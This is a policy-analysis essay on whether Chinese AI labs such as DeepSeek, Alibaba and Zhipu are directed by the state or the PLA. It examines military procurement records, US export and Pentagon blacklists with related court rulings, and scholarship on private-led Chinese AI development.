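TVB News' *US official* (2025) relayed the most concrete figure, that procurement records for the PLA refer to DeepSeek more than 150 times. Such a reference may only be a buyer's specification. If a unit asks for a translation tool that runs on a DeepSeek model, the record names DeepSeek even if nobody at the company knows of the request.

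The official also alleged that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* notes that this goes beyond the legal duty to provide data on request, because it suggests that DeepSeek is already providing it. That would be an actual case of cooperation, which the House Select Committee had not been able to show two months earlier, but it remains an assertion by an anonymous official.

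In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, made a related charge in a letter to the commerce secretary. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that documents Nvidia gave the committee showed Nvidia staff had provided DeepSeek with extensive technical assistance. The alleged military use came after that assistance. If helping to build a model that an army later adopts made a company a military collaborator, the charge would apply to Nvidia as well as DeepSeek. Moolenaar's letter is better evidence that American engineering reached the PLA indirectly than that DeepSeek was working for the PLA.

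In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba was helping the Chinese military act against American targets. Alibaba denied it. The company is harder to assess than DeepSeek because its large cloud business could serve the armed forces without involving the team that builds Qwen. Even if the memo is right, it would take further evidence to show that the military has any say in the Qwen team's work.

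### Reading the army's purchase requests

Procurement records are the best public evidence on military ties, and anyone who reads Chinese can check them. A military unit posts a request for proposals that describes the system it wants, sometimes naming the model or the chip. A later notice may name the winner. Analysts collect these documents in bulk, search them for terms such as "DeepSeek" or "A100", and look up who owns the winning companies.

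The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) identifies dozens of notices, posted on a PLA procurement platform over six months, that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That number is tiny for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, but the paper treats the focus on one company as significant. The contracts to develop AI tools went to what the foundation calls defence companies. The paper also describes DeepSeek as moving "deeper into the orbit of the Party-state", but purchase notices that DeepSeek did not write cannot support so strong a conclusion.

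The most influential work comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). SANA, the Syrian state news agency, reports that the 2026 annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites an April CSET assessment of the Chinese army's pursuit of Nvidia chips. The description matches *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), an Emerging Technology Observatory paper that McFaul and Bresnick of CSET published two days before a House committee was due to discuss new chip restrictions.

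The article reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, based on an analysis of "thousands" of AI-related procurement documents from the previous three years. It gives no exact totals and draws on both published studies and research still under way. One of the published studies, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, appeared in February 2026. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, it covers thousands of requests from January 2023 to the end of 2024, so the whole sample predates the release of R1.

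The individual documents are more informative than the totals. In August 2025 one PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another asked for DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber training range that would connect to "DeepSeek and other large models" and include "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. These are military purposes, and they show that the PLA is interested in the labs' models.

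In one of the hardware requests, made in May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. It wanted them for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures using two models, "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Sixteen chips are enough to run or adapt models of that size, but DeepSeek's own stockpile is some three thousand times larger. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek retrained on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory was asking to use a model based on Meta's work, even though the PLA does not direct Meta, so a request to use a model is not enough to show that the PLA directs its developer.

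A second group of researchers studied chip procurement. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), from the business-intelligence firm WireScreen, draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traces 374 companies, universities, military units and intermediaries. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that military units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Because the first controls on such chips date from October 2022, some of the earlier requests may have been for hardware that was legal to sell at the time.

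The tenders show that Chinese military units keep asking for American chips, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the military "simply can't rely" on them. McFaul and Bresnick are careful to say that they can't tell how many the PLA actually uses, and that many of the documents require domestic technology instead. They are less careful about the labs' models, concluding that the PLA "is deploying" them for military purposes when most of their evidence consists of requests. Some units surely are deploying them, but requests can go unanswered and pilot projects can fail.

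The sample of purchasing records is also biased, because the PLA's most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear on a public website. The records probably overrepresent routine purchases such as office software.

### Who sells to the army

Many of the PLA's AI suppliers are private. In an earlier CSET study of 338 entities that had won AI-related PLA contracts, close to three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", companies outside the established defence industry that reported no state ownership. Another Jamestown analysis, of hundreds of tenders involving DeepSeek, found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build its models into military systems. One of the larger winners is 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan with clearance for classified projects.

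These counts rely on what companies report about their own ownership, and they do not show which suppliers received most of the money. Still, they fit the Pentagon's description of a defence sector in which large state-owned companies face little competition and have little reason to become efficient, which gives the army good reason to buy from other companies.

The finding weakens the common argument that private ownership keeps a company away from the PLA, so DeepSeek's ownership doesn't rule out military ties. It also weakens the opposing argument that military-civil fusion has given the PLA influence over the frontier labs. The figures show only that fusion has opened the PLA's market to private business. Most of these private suppliers are contractors that bid for military work, much as small firms do in other countries, and the published accounts rarely name frontier labs as sellers.

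### From use to control

The simplest way for the PLA to obtain a lab's models requires no cooperation from the lab. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many models, so PLA engineers can download them like anyone else. The company receives no order or payment and may not know that the PLA is using its models. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA can get civilian AI by adopting open models "like DeepSeek's" as well as through contracts with new vendors.

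A military contract with an integrator such as 100 Trust shows only that the integrator knowingly works for the military. A contract with DeepSeek itself would make the lab a military supplier and give Washington a good reason to treat it as one, but it still would not show that the army sets the lab's research agenda. Few people would infer that the Pentagon decides what Google trains next, even though it has put Google's Gemini models on a platform for millions of its personnel. The Pentagon has also announced that xAI's Grok models would follow. DefenseScoop reported both moves in its article on the Pentagon's China report.

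An obvious weakness of the comparison is that an American company can refuse a military contract and say so publicly, whereas a Chinese lab that turned the PLA down would be taking a serious risk. American planners therefore have good reason to assume that any capability a Chinese lab has will be available to the PLA in a crisis. That risk explains less about what the labs do now, because the PLA has little need to pressure them while it can get most of what it could demand by downloading the best open-weight models for free.

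Evidence of military control might be a research programme that a lab began on an officer's instruction, military money tied to technical milestones, or a strong model that a lab kept from the public because the army wanted it first. Neither the tenders nor the rest of the public record on the frontier labs contains a documented case of this kind. The unnamed official's claim about DeepSeek, if true, would not show military control either, since a company can willingly help an army and still choose its own research. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter chip controls and have read many of these documents, write that "to our knowledge" commercial labs, "not the Chinese government", are developing China's most capable models.

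### The Commerce Department's "adversary AI"

In the autumn of 2025 the US Commerce Department published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that used the phrase "adversary AI". Its testers compared the models with American ones on performance, cost, security and censorship. They found DeepSeek's models generally weaker, easier to manipulate into following malicious instructions, and more likely to repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

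The department had applied the label "adversary" to the models' country of origin before anyone ran a test, so the label was not a finding. The censorship findings cannot distinguish DeepSeek from other Chinese labs, which all work under the 2023 content rules. The security findings are even weaker evidence of state direction. A model that can be manipulated with simple tricks usually comes from a developer that spent little on safety training, and the flaw would cause as much trouble for a PLA unit that built the model into its own systems as for an American bank. A tester could have reproduced every security result without knowing the developer's name, and the results do not show who decided what the lab should build.

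## How sanctions lists label AI companies as state or military proxies

Unlike the "adversary AI" label in the Commerce Department's evaluation, two official lists have legal force, and people who argue about China often cite them as proof of a company's ties to the state or military. The House Select Committee, for example, cited China Mobile's listing on one of them in its case against DeepSeek. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List of organizations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The Pentagon keeps the 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", named after a section of a 2021 defence law. Officials apply a different test for each list, though the press tends to call both blacklists, and neither test requires officials to show that the Chinese state directs the company.

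### The Entity List

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names to the Entity List by majority vote. According to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that an organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Because the test concerns conduct, a wholly private company can meet it.

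The US Commerce Department publishes the names and addresses of listed companies in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, usually with a sentence or two of explanation for a whole group. It doesn't publish the evidence. Sending a listed company any item covered by US export rules then requires a licence, and Commerce often starts from the presumption that it will refuse. The listing doesn't stop Americans from using the company's models.

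A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but removal takes a unanimous vote. Companies also have little recourse in court, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies use to challenge badly reasoned government actions. Nearly all the litigation described below therefore concerns the Pentagon's list.

### The Pentagon's list

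The secretary of defense must publish a list of Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States every year until the end of 2030. The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases List of People's Republic of China (PRC) Military Companies* describes the list as part of "highlighting and countering" China's military-civil fusion strategy. Members of Congress also propose names, and in a December 2025 letter the House China Select Committee (2025) urged the Pentagon to add companies from several industries, including makers of "large-scale AI models".

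Diplomacy seems to affect when the Pentagon publishes its list. On 13 February 2026 it released a new version and withdrew it about an hour later. It reissued the list in June, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military* said the department had taken the list down to review it. But according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the only notable difference in the June version was that two memory-chip makers stayed on. If so, the government's view of the companies barely changed during the four months of review.

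Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with companies on the list, and from 2027 it also may not buy their products through third parties. Nor may it hire a contractor whose lobbyists work for a listed company. Other laws cut listed companies off from some Homeland Security and Energy Department money. These restrictions are not sanctions in the strict sense, and American consumers and businesses can still buy from the companies.

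A company can ask the Pentagon to reconsider, and must send evidence with its request. In its June notice, the Pentagon removed ten entities from the previous list and gave no reasons.

### What makes a "Chinese military company"

The law offers two routes to designation. Under the first, a company qualifies if it is "directly or indirectly owned by, controlled by, or beneficially owned by" one of a set of Chinese bodies, is "affiliated with" one of them, or acts as its agent "in an official or unofficial capacity". The law defines "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association". The bodies include the PLA, the police, the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). They also include SASAC, which supervises China's central state-owned enterprises, and SASTIND, which oversees defence science.

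The original text covered only the PLA and other organizations under the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. A writer for Lawfare concluded at the time that Congress was worried about the Chinese military "rather than the Chinese state broadly". In December 2024 Congress added the ministries and the words "affiliated with". A company can now qualify as a Chinese military company through its association with a ministry that regulates telecoms or an agency that holds the state's shares in power stations.

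The second route covers companies that are a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Under the statute, a company can qualify by "knowingly receiving assistance from the Government of China" through science and technology efforts begun by "the Chinese military industrial planning apparatus". It can also qualify through an affiliation with MIIT, SASAC or the PLA, an address in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, or a licence for military production. Of these criteria, only the licence necessarily involves work for the armed forces.

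The Pentagon counts state awards as assistance, and repeatedly cites two of them in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). MIIT gives "Little Giant" status to thousands of specialized smaller companies, and "Single Champion" status goes to manufacturers that lead a niche market. JA Solar, a solar panel maker, is on the list solely because it holds both.

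There is a sensible case for drafting the law this broadly. Military-civil fusion is supposed to work through subsidies, zones and joint research, so a test that required a signed military contract would miss most of it. The main legal consequence is also modest, because the Pentagon is only choosing its own suppliers. But the category's name can mislead readers who take it literally. The FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the list as naming companies that support Beijing's fusion programme. "Support" suggests that a company contributes something, while several of the criteria concern what it receives or where its offices are.

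### The AI companies, 2019 to 2026

The Commerce Department added the first large group of AI companies to the Entity List in October 2019, including SenseTime and Megvii, which specialize in facial recognition, and iFlytek, which specializes in speech. It cited their part in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, a human rights charge unrelated to the PLA. These companies sold products to the state, which is a closer tie than most of those in the later listings, but a company that supplies police cameras can still decide for itself what to research.

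In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to the 1260H list without publishing a reason. Later that month the Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List. Zhipu was the first Chinese developer of large language models on that list.

In March 2025 Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that releases open models, and six units of Inspur, a server maker, to the Entity List. It accused the academy of developing large models and advanced chips for defence purposes, and the Inspur units of contributing to supercomputers for military use. These accusations are more specific than the one against Zhipu because Commerce specified a product and a purpose in each. It did not publish its evidence for either.

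The Pentagon's June 2026 list was the first to include a reason for listing each company, as Congress had required. The table shows the reasons published in the Federal Register for the AI companies on the list.

| Company | Tie to a listed body | Ground for "fusion contributor" |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
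| SenseTime | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| Tencent | Indirectly affiliated with the PLA | None given |
| Inspur | Indirectly affiliated with MIIT and SASTIND | Affiliated with MIIT and SASAC |
| CloudWalk | Indirectly owned by and affiliated with SASAC | "Little Giant" award |
| Yitu | Indirectly owned by SASAC; indirectly affiliated with MIIT, SASAC, SASTIND and the PLA | None given |

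The reasons given for listing Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime are identical apart from the names. No entry includes details of the affiliation. For a Chinese internet company it could be almost anything, since the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the industry and state-owned enterprises are among the biggest customers for cloud services.

The entry for Alibaba is the most surprising because it cites only ties to SASAC and MIIT. Seven months earlier, the press had reported on a White House memo that accused the company of helping the Chinese military. The Pentagon had good reason to use such evidence, and it did cite a tie to the PLA for Tencent. It may have kept the stronger material on Alibaba in the classified version of the list, but the published entry does not confirm the memo's accusation.

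Alibaba is the only one of the six frontier labs on the June list. DeepSeek is not on it, although congressional committees have accused DeepSeek more often than any other lab. Its absence is weak evidence of its independence, because the law covers only companies that operate in the United States in some way. The definition is also broad enough that the Pentagon could probably make a case against DeepSeek. China Mobile and China Telecom, both owned by SASAC, have been investors in DeepSeek since the autumn.

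### What the judges accepted

Companies have challenged the Pentagon's label in court since 2021, when a federal judge in Washington blocked the designation of the phone maker Xiaomi under an older law. The Pentagon had relied mostly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. The judge took "affiliated with" to mean something close to control or common ownership, and found errors that "do not inspire confidence" in the department's care. The Pentagon dropped the designation two months later. Congress has since defined "affiliated with" more loosely and allowed certain state awards to count toward a designation, so a company in Xiaomi's position would find it harder to win today.

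The Pentagon did better in court in July 2025, when Judge Paul Friedman upheld its designation of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Shepardson (2025), in *China-based Hesai appeals ruling over US linking firm to Chinese military*, reported that Friedman relied on the technology's military applications, security concerns about Chinese sensor makers and Hesai's cooperation with Chinese agencies. Only the last of these is about the company's relationship with the state. *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported that Friedman also held that a company can be listed without supplying China's defence industry. If potential military use carries that much weight, any Chinese developer of general-purpose AI models is vulnerable to designation, because all such models have military applications.

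In September 2025 Friedman also ruled against the drone maker DJI. The appeal shows that little evidence of state assistance can be enough. The Pentagon's published evidence was that China's planning commission had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", one of 1,636. A news article said that such centres receive tax breaks and cash subsidies of 5 to 15 million yuan. DJI denied that it had received anything through the award. In August 2026 the appeals court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to infer that it had (Garcia, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*).

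The award counted as military assistance because the Pentagon describes the planning commission as "an organ of the [Chinese] military industrial planning apparatus". The commission does economic planning for a defence mobilization body and so "connects to" the Central Military Commission. DJI did not dispute this description. But the commission also plans the whole Chinese economy and co-signed the 2023 rules for chatbots. On the Pentagon's reading, almost any award or subsidy it gives, even to a foreign company, could count as help from the military planning apparatus. DJI argued that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same recognition. Garcia answered that the record contained no facts about those companies and that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every company before listing one.

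Garcia nevertheless sent part of the case back. The Pentagon also had to find that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, and it had blacked out its entire explanation of that finding except the heading. Friedman had never looked at the unredacted version. He had upheld the finding using arguments from the government's lawyers and from other parts of the report, which courts may not do.

Four days later, the same judge wrote the ruling that reversed Hesai's defeat. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) held that the Pentagon must tell a company that it intends to list it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making a final decision. The court did not consider the quality of the evidence against Hesai. Both companies remain on the list while their cases continue (Todd, 2026, *Litigators of the Week*).

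In these cases, judges ask whether the Pentagon had "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept", rather than deciding for themselves whether a company is military. They defer to officials even more than usual in national security matters. A ruling for the Pentagon therefore means only that its conclusion was permissible, so a ruling against it is more informative.

On 7 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon had misread its own sources about WuXi, a company that runs laboratories for drug makers. The Pentagon had reported that a state-owned aviation group held 5.32 percent of WuXi, but WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of a fund belonging to that group. WuXi calculated that the fund had owned about 0.001 percent of the company, worth about $200,000.

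The Pentagon had also cited studies with five universities that SASTIND supervises, including Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and a study at a PLA hospital. A Chinese government table of approvals listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory that processed samples. It also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a Peking University hospital. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that, by the report's logic, the Pentagon could make "a member of the Big Ten a Chinese military company". The judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing the designation while the case continues.

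The published reasons for listing Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are about as brief as the one for WuXi. Each is one or two sentences that assert an affiliation without describing it. WuXi learned the three grounds for its listing only by suing, and all three turned out to be based on mistakes. The evidence against the AI companies may be much better, but outsiders can't tell from the notice.

Alibaba sued in June 2026, saying the Pentagon had put it on its China military blacklist without evidence (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). On 26 October a federal judge in California stopped the government from penalizing contractors that share lobbyists with Alibaba. Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* notes that the company stays on the list in the meantime. According to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle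 against Pentagon* (2026), the judge wants to examine the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the designation.

### Reading Zhipu's listing

Zhipu has more visible ties to the state than most frontier labs, so it is a good test of what outsiders can learn from a listing. The Federal Register (2025) entry gives one shared reason for listing Zhipu and its nine related companies. That reason, quoted in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, is the allegation that they advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research".

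Some of the five kinds of state involvement clearly apply to Zhipu, a Tsinghua spin-out. By the time of the listing, its shareholders included an investment company of Beijing's Haidian district, so it had some state ownership and public funding. Its shareholders also included Alibaba, Tencent and an investment arm of Saudi Aramco, which would be unusual owners for a proxy of the Chinese army. Zhipu is in the same position as every other Chinese lab on permission and compelled cooperation.

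Commerce cited none of this. It said that Zhipu's research helps the armed forces modernize but did not explain how. Zhipu might have built something to a military unit's instructions, sold a finished model to a contractor, or published weights that the PLA downloaded. The word "integration" hints at more than publication, but Commerce named no unit, contract or system.

Zhipu's customers would be the best place to look for military ties. Its share prospectus, published after Commerce listed the company, shows that most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. Unlike a free download, such a sale involves a contract and a known buyer, so a sale to the military should leave a record. If Commerce had such a record in January 2025, publishing even the date and type of buyer would have made its charge against Zhipu much stronger.

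Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees" with the decision, according to *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity* (2025), in which the Azerbaijani outlet Report relays the South China Morning Post. Geopolitechs adds that the company claimed not to rely on American large-model technology. The denial is weak evidence, since a company that did supply the army would also deny it.

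The listing is still some evidence that Zhipu's work had reached the armed forces, and a reason to refuse it sensitive equipment. The officials who voted on it can read intelligence that outsiders can't, and they chose Zhipu when they could have chosen several other Chinese labs. But the listing is only weak evidence that the armed forces, or anyone else in the party-state, decided what Zhipu would build, because the committee did not need to consider that question.

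MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), an analysis from a regulatory news service, went further, presenting the listing as a result of Zhipu's "closeness to the Chinese government". That closeness grew in March 2025, two months after the listing, when state-owned investors in Hangzhou and other cities put more than a billion yuan into the company. Their stakes are evidence about Zhipu today, but they can't have been the reason for the listing. Losing access to American suppliers may have made Zhipu more willing to take their money.

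## The scholarship that puts private firms in the lead

Since 2018, several China specialists have asked who decides what Chinese AI companies build, and most of them answer that the companies do. In this private-initiative account, firms set the course of Chinese AI, local governments compete to attract them, and Beijing coordinates them only weakly.

People who hold this view often treat three claims as one: that private firms build China's best models, that the central government coordinates them weakly, and that the state matters little to their success. The evidence that private firms build the best models is strong, and the evidence of weak coordination is fairly good up to early 2025. None of this evidence shows that the state matters little, and few of these scholars say so.

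### Who builds the models

The early case for private leadership relied on dates. Triolo and Scott pointed out in *China's AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration*, a 2019 article for the news site The China Project, that SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Malong had all started by 2014. These companies had published research, won competitions and filed patents well before the State Council issued its AI plan in 2017. "Companies lead, and then the government supports their growth," they wrote. They gave much of the credit to foreign companies' research labs in China, where many founders had trained, and to Chinese and foreign venture capital.

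Triolo and Scott also claimed that the best of these companies would have stayed world-class without any government support. Their evidence is that the older ones were doing well before 2017, but a company's founding date doesn't show who later bought its products. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu all worked on image recognition, and Triolo and Scott concede that the government bought their products for security uses. Cheng and Lim (2025) report in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* that state shareholders later held almost 24 percent of Yitu.

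The argument from dates also fails for most of today's frontier labs, which started after the 2017 plan. The most systematic evidence on these labs comes from the government's register of AI services. Article 17 of the 2023 rules, quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, requires companies to file any generative AI service that has "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilize people. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group, analysed more than 6,000 of these records, running to November 2025.

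Qian used two sets of filings. One lists generative AI services and shows who launched each model, where and when. It covers developers, who train a model or adapt an open one, and deployers, who put someone else's model into a product unchanged. The other set lists individual functions that generate text, images, video or audio, and Qian used it to see what the leading developers were working on.

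Private companies dominated both development and deployment from 2023 onward. They included the AI giants, companies from other industries such as the education group TAL, and a few foreign firms such as Tesla. State bodies became more active but remained secondary. China Mobile had filed three models, China Telecom five and Inspur seven. Some public laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, were building general-purpose models, but most universities and government offices built models for narrow subjects. Tongji University's civil engineers made CivilGPT, and an information centre in Guangxi made a model for legal work between China and Southeast Asia. Among the deployers, public hospitals had registered five medical assistants and state-controlled banks seven customer-service bots.

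The filings also suggest that companies were responding to their own customers. Alibaba put AI into its shopping, food-delivery and office apps, and ByteDance put it into Douyin and its office software. The four biggest technology companies all offered virtual humans, which can host shopping livestreams. A planner dividing up the work would probably have avoided that much duplication. Qian found that a minority of frontier developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, concentrated on large general-purpose text models.

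The companies also reacted to one another. Filings of products built on existing models rose about three months after DeepSeek released R1, and filings of newly developed models rose about six months after. Allowing for the regulator's review time, this is consistent with companies rushing to use DeepSeek's model or compete with it.

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for more than 80 percent of development and deployment, and the top three for more than 60 percent. These places have the money and the engineers, but their local governments also pay companies for filing models. Qian warns against using the number of filings to measure innovation, because some companies may have registered a model, or chosen a city, to get the payment. She describes the system as a hybrid of planning and markets.

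The register has large gaps. It lists DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single entry, and does the same for all the versions of Qwen, so most of the important technical work of 2025 is missing. It also omits systems that companies use internally, products they sell abroad and military research. Filings usually lag development by two to five months, and Qian acknowledges that her data are not perfectly clean. Carnegie Endowment researchers describe state-owned enterprises and local governments hurrying to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, partly for political reasons. The register would not show any models they installed for their own staff.

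A simple count also gives a bank's chatbot the same weight as DeepSeek. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, another analysis of the register, attributed about 22 percent of generative AI tools to state-affiliated bodies, which is more than "niche" suggests. But it found that China Mobile was almost the only central state-owned enterprise doing innovative work. Qian's data build partly on Trivium's, so the two counts are not independent.

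A ranking of the best models is a more useful measure of quality than a count of filings. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues found 22 Chinese open-weight models ranked above the best American one on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. All 22 came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the food-delivery company Meituan. Developers can game such rankings, but a state laboratory would have to be badly underrated to belong near the top. The ownership evidence also suggests that private firms lead, with some qualification. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) describes China's AI boom as founder-controlled, financed by big technology companies and "in places, state-funded".

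All this is good evidence about who builds the AI systems, but it doesn't show who gives the instructions. If a ministry ordered a private company to build a chatbot, the register would still list it as a private company's product. The register also leaves out military research, where such an order is perhaps most likely.

### How weakly Beijing coordinates

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argued that Beijing's 2017 plan mostly gave a national label to what provinces and companies were already doing. He quoted and disputed a statement in a report for the US Congress that most analysts saw a "unified, whole-of-government effort" behind Chinese AI.

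Zeng's explanation starts with the market reforms of the late 1970s, which made local governments responsible for growth in their areas. They compete for companies, workers and investment, and can adapt or even ignore central policy. Beijing therefore relies on slogans, which it keeps vague enough for every province to use. When a slogan catches on, the provinces appear to be working together, though each is seeking money and companies for itself.

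Part of the evidence is timing. In 2015 and 2016, 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans, and all 14 issued more after the State Council's announcement. Zeng thinks some provinces were relabelling old plans to qualify for central support. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, but Zeng found that the targets of just 11 provinces added up to 344 billion. Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national goal. One widely cited estimate put the industry's actual size in 2019 at 57 billion.

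A central planner who controlled the provinces would probably not have let them promise more than twice the national target. But the timing is less clear than Zeng suggests. His example of an early provincial plan is Guangdong's February 2016 plan for intelligent manufacturing, and Beijing had launched its own manufacturing programme, Made in China 2025, nine months earlier. Guangdong acted before the 2017 national AI plan, but it may have been following the older central programme.

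Zeng calls the process "bottom-up", and uses the term both for provinces that acted before Beijing and for private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. But provinces are part of the party-state, so a province that acts early is evidence of state activity as well as evidence against central command. His figures show only that local officials moved before national ones. To argue that firms moved before officials of any kind, he relies on more general examples, such as bike-sharing and digital payments, which entrepreneurs developed without state orders.

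Jeffrey Ding, whose work Zeng draws on, had put the point more cautiously in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He used his own translations of Chinese documents and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. Ding listed the "top-down and monolithic" picture of Chinese AI as a myth, but granted in the accompanying correction that the central government plays "an important guiding role". He described agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments as pursuing their own interests within that guidance.

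The central agencies could not agree on who was in charge. A 2016 plan gave four of them responsibility for AI. In 2017 the State Council put an implementation office under the Ministry of Science and Technology and did not mention the other three. One of those, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published its own three-year plan that December. Fifteen government bodies had a part in the office once it was set up.

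Ding also compared AI with biotechnology, which the state had supported in much the same way since the 1980s. The difference was the size of the companies. BGI, China's genomics giant, raised $81 million when it went public, about a three-hundredth of what Alibaba had raised. In 2017 Alibaba announced $15 billion of research spending on AI and related fields. Officials depended on companies like Alibaba for knowledge as well as money. The industry ministry called in 30 leading companies to help develop the indicators for its three-year plan. Ding took this as a sign of strong state guidance, but it also suggests that officials could not set sensible targets on their own.

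Both studies describe a period when Beijing was unusually permissive. Carnegie Endowment researchers divide the years since 2017 into four eras and argue that Beijing tightens its control over technology companies when leaders feel confident about China's technology and economy, and loosens it when they feel weak.

| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Treatment of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
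| Go-Go (2017 to early 2020) | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown (2020 to late 2022) | Level with the US in key areas, perhaps ahead | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020, 8.4 percent in 2021 | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms |
| Catch-Up (late 2022 to early 2025) | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules, more room for industry |
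| Crossroads (from early 2025) | At the frontier, after R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half | Early signs of tighter control |

On this account, companies often move first and officials respond. ChatGPT and R1 both surprised Beijing and led it to change its policy. In the Crackdown Era, however, the state acted first, and showed that it can be very good at stopping companies even if it struggles to coordinate them. It stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked the private tutoring industry.

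The pattern doesn't fit perfectly. The researchers write that technological confidence and economic growth diverged for the first time after R1, but by their own description the Go-Go Era already combined steady growth with a sense of being behind. The crackdown also began in 2020, the weakest year for growth in the table. Four periods are too few to test a theory with two causes, so the eras are more useful for description than for forecasting.

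The timing of the other evidence limits what it can show. Ding and Zeng described the Go-Go Era, and DeepSeek built its early models in the Catch-Up Era, when Beijing badly wanted growth and had good reason to leave developers alone. The labs may have lost that freedom once R1 restored official confidence.

Weak coordination may also be partly deliberate. Yang and Zhang (2026) compare the Chinese government to a platform company, which sets up a market and lets firms compete in it. The owner of an online marketplace decides who may sell and on what terms, but lets each seller choose what to stock. If the comparison is right, Beijing can use competition to produce stronger companies without choosing their products.

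### Talent, infrastructure and protected markets

Analysts who give the state more credit usually accept that private companies built the models, and ask where those companies got their resources. A month after R1's release, Ruby Scanlon of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in Lawfare that DeepSeek's success was the product of "a deeply embedded state-backed innovation strategy". She pointed to subsidies, public computing projects, and research grants to Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder had studied.

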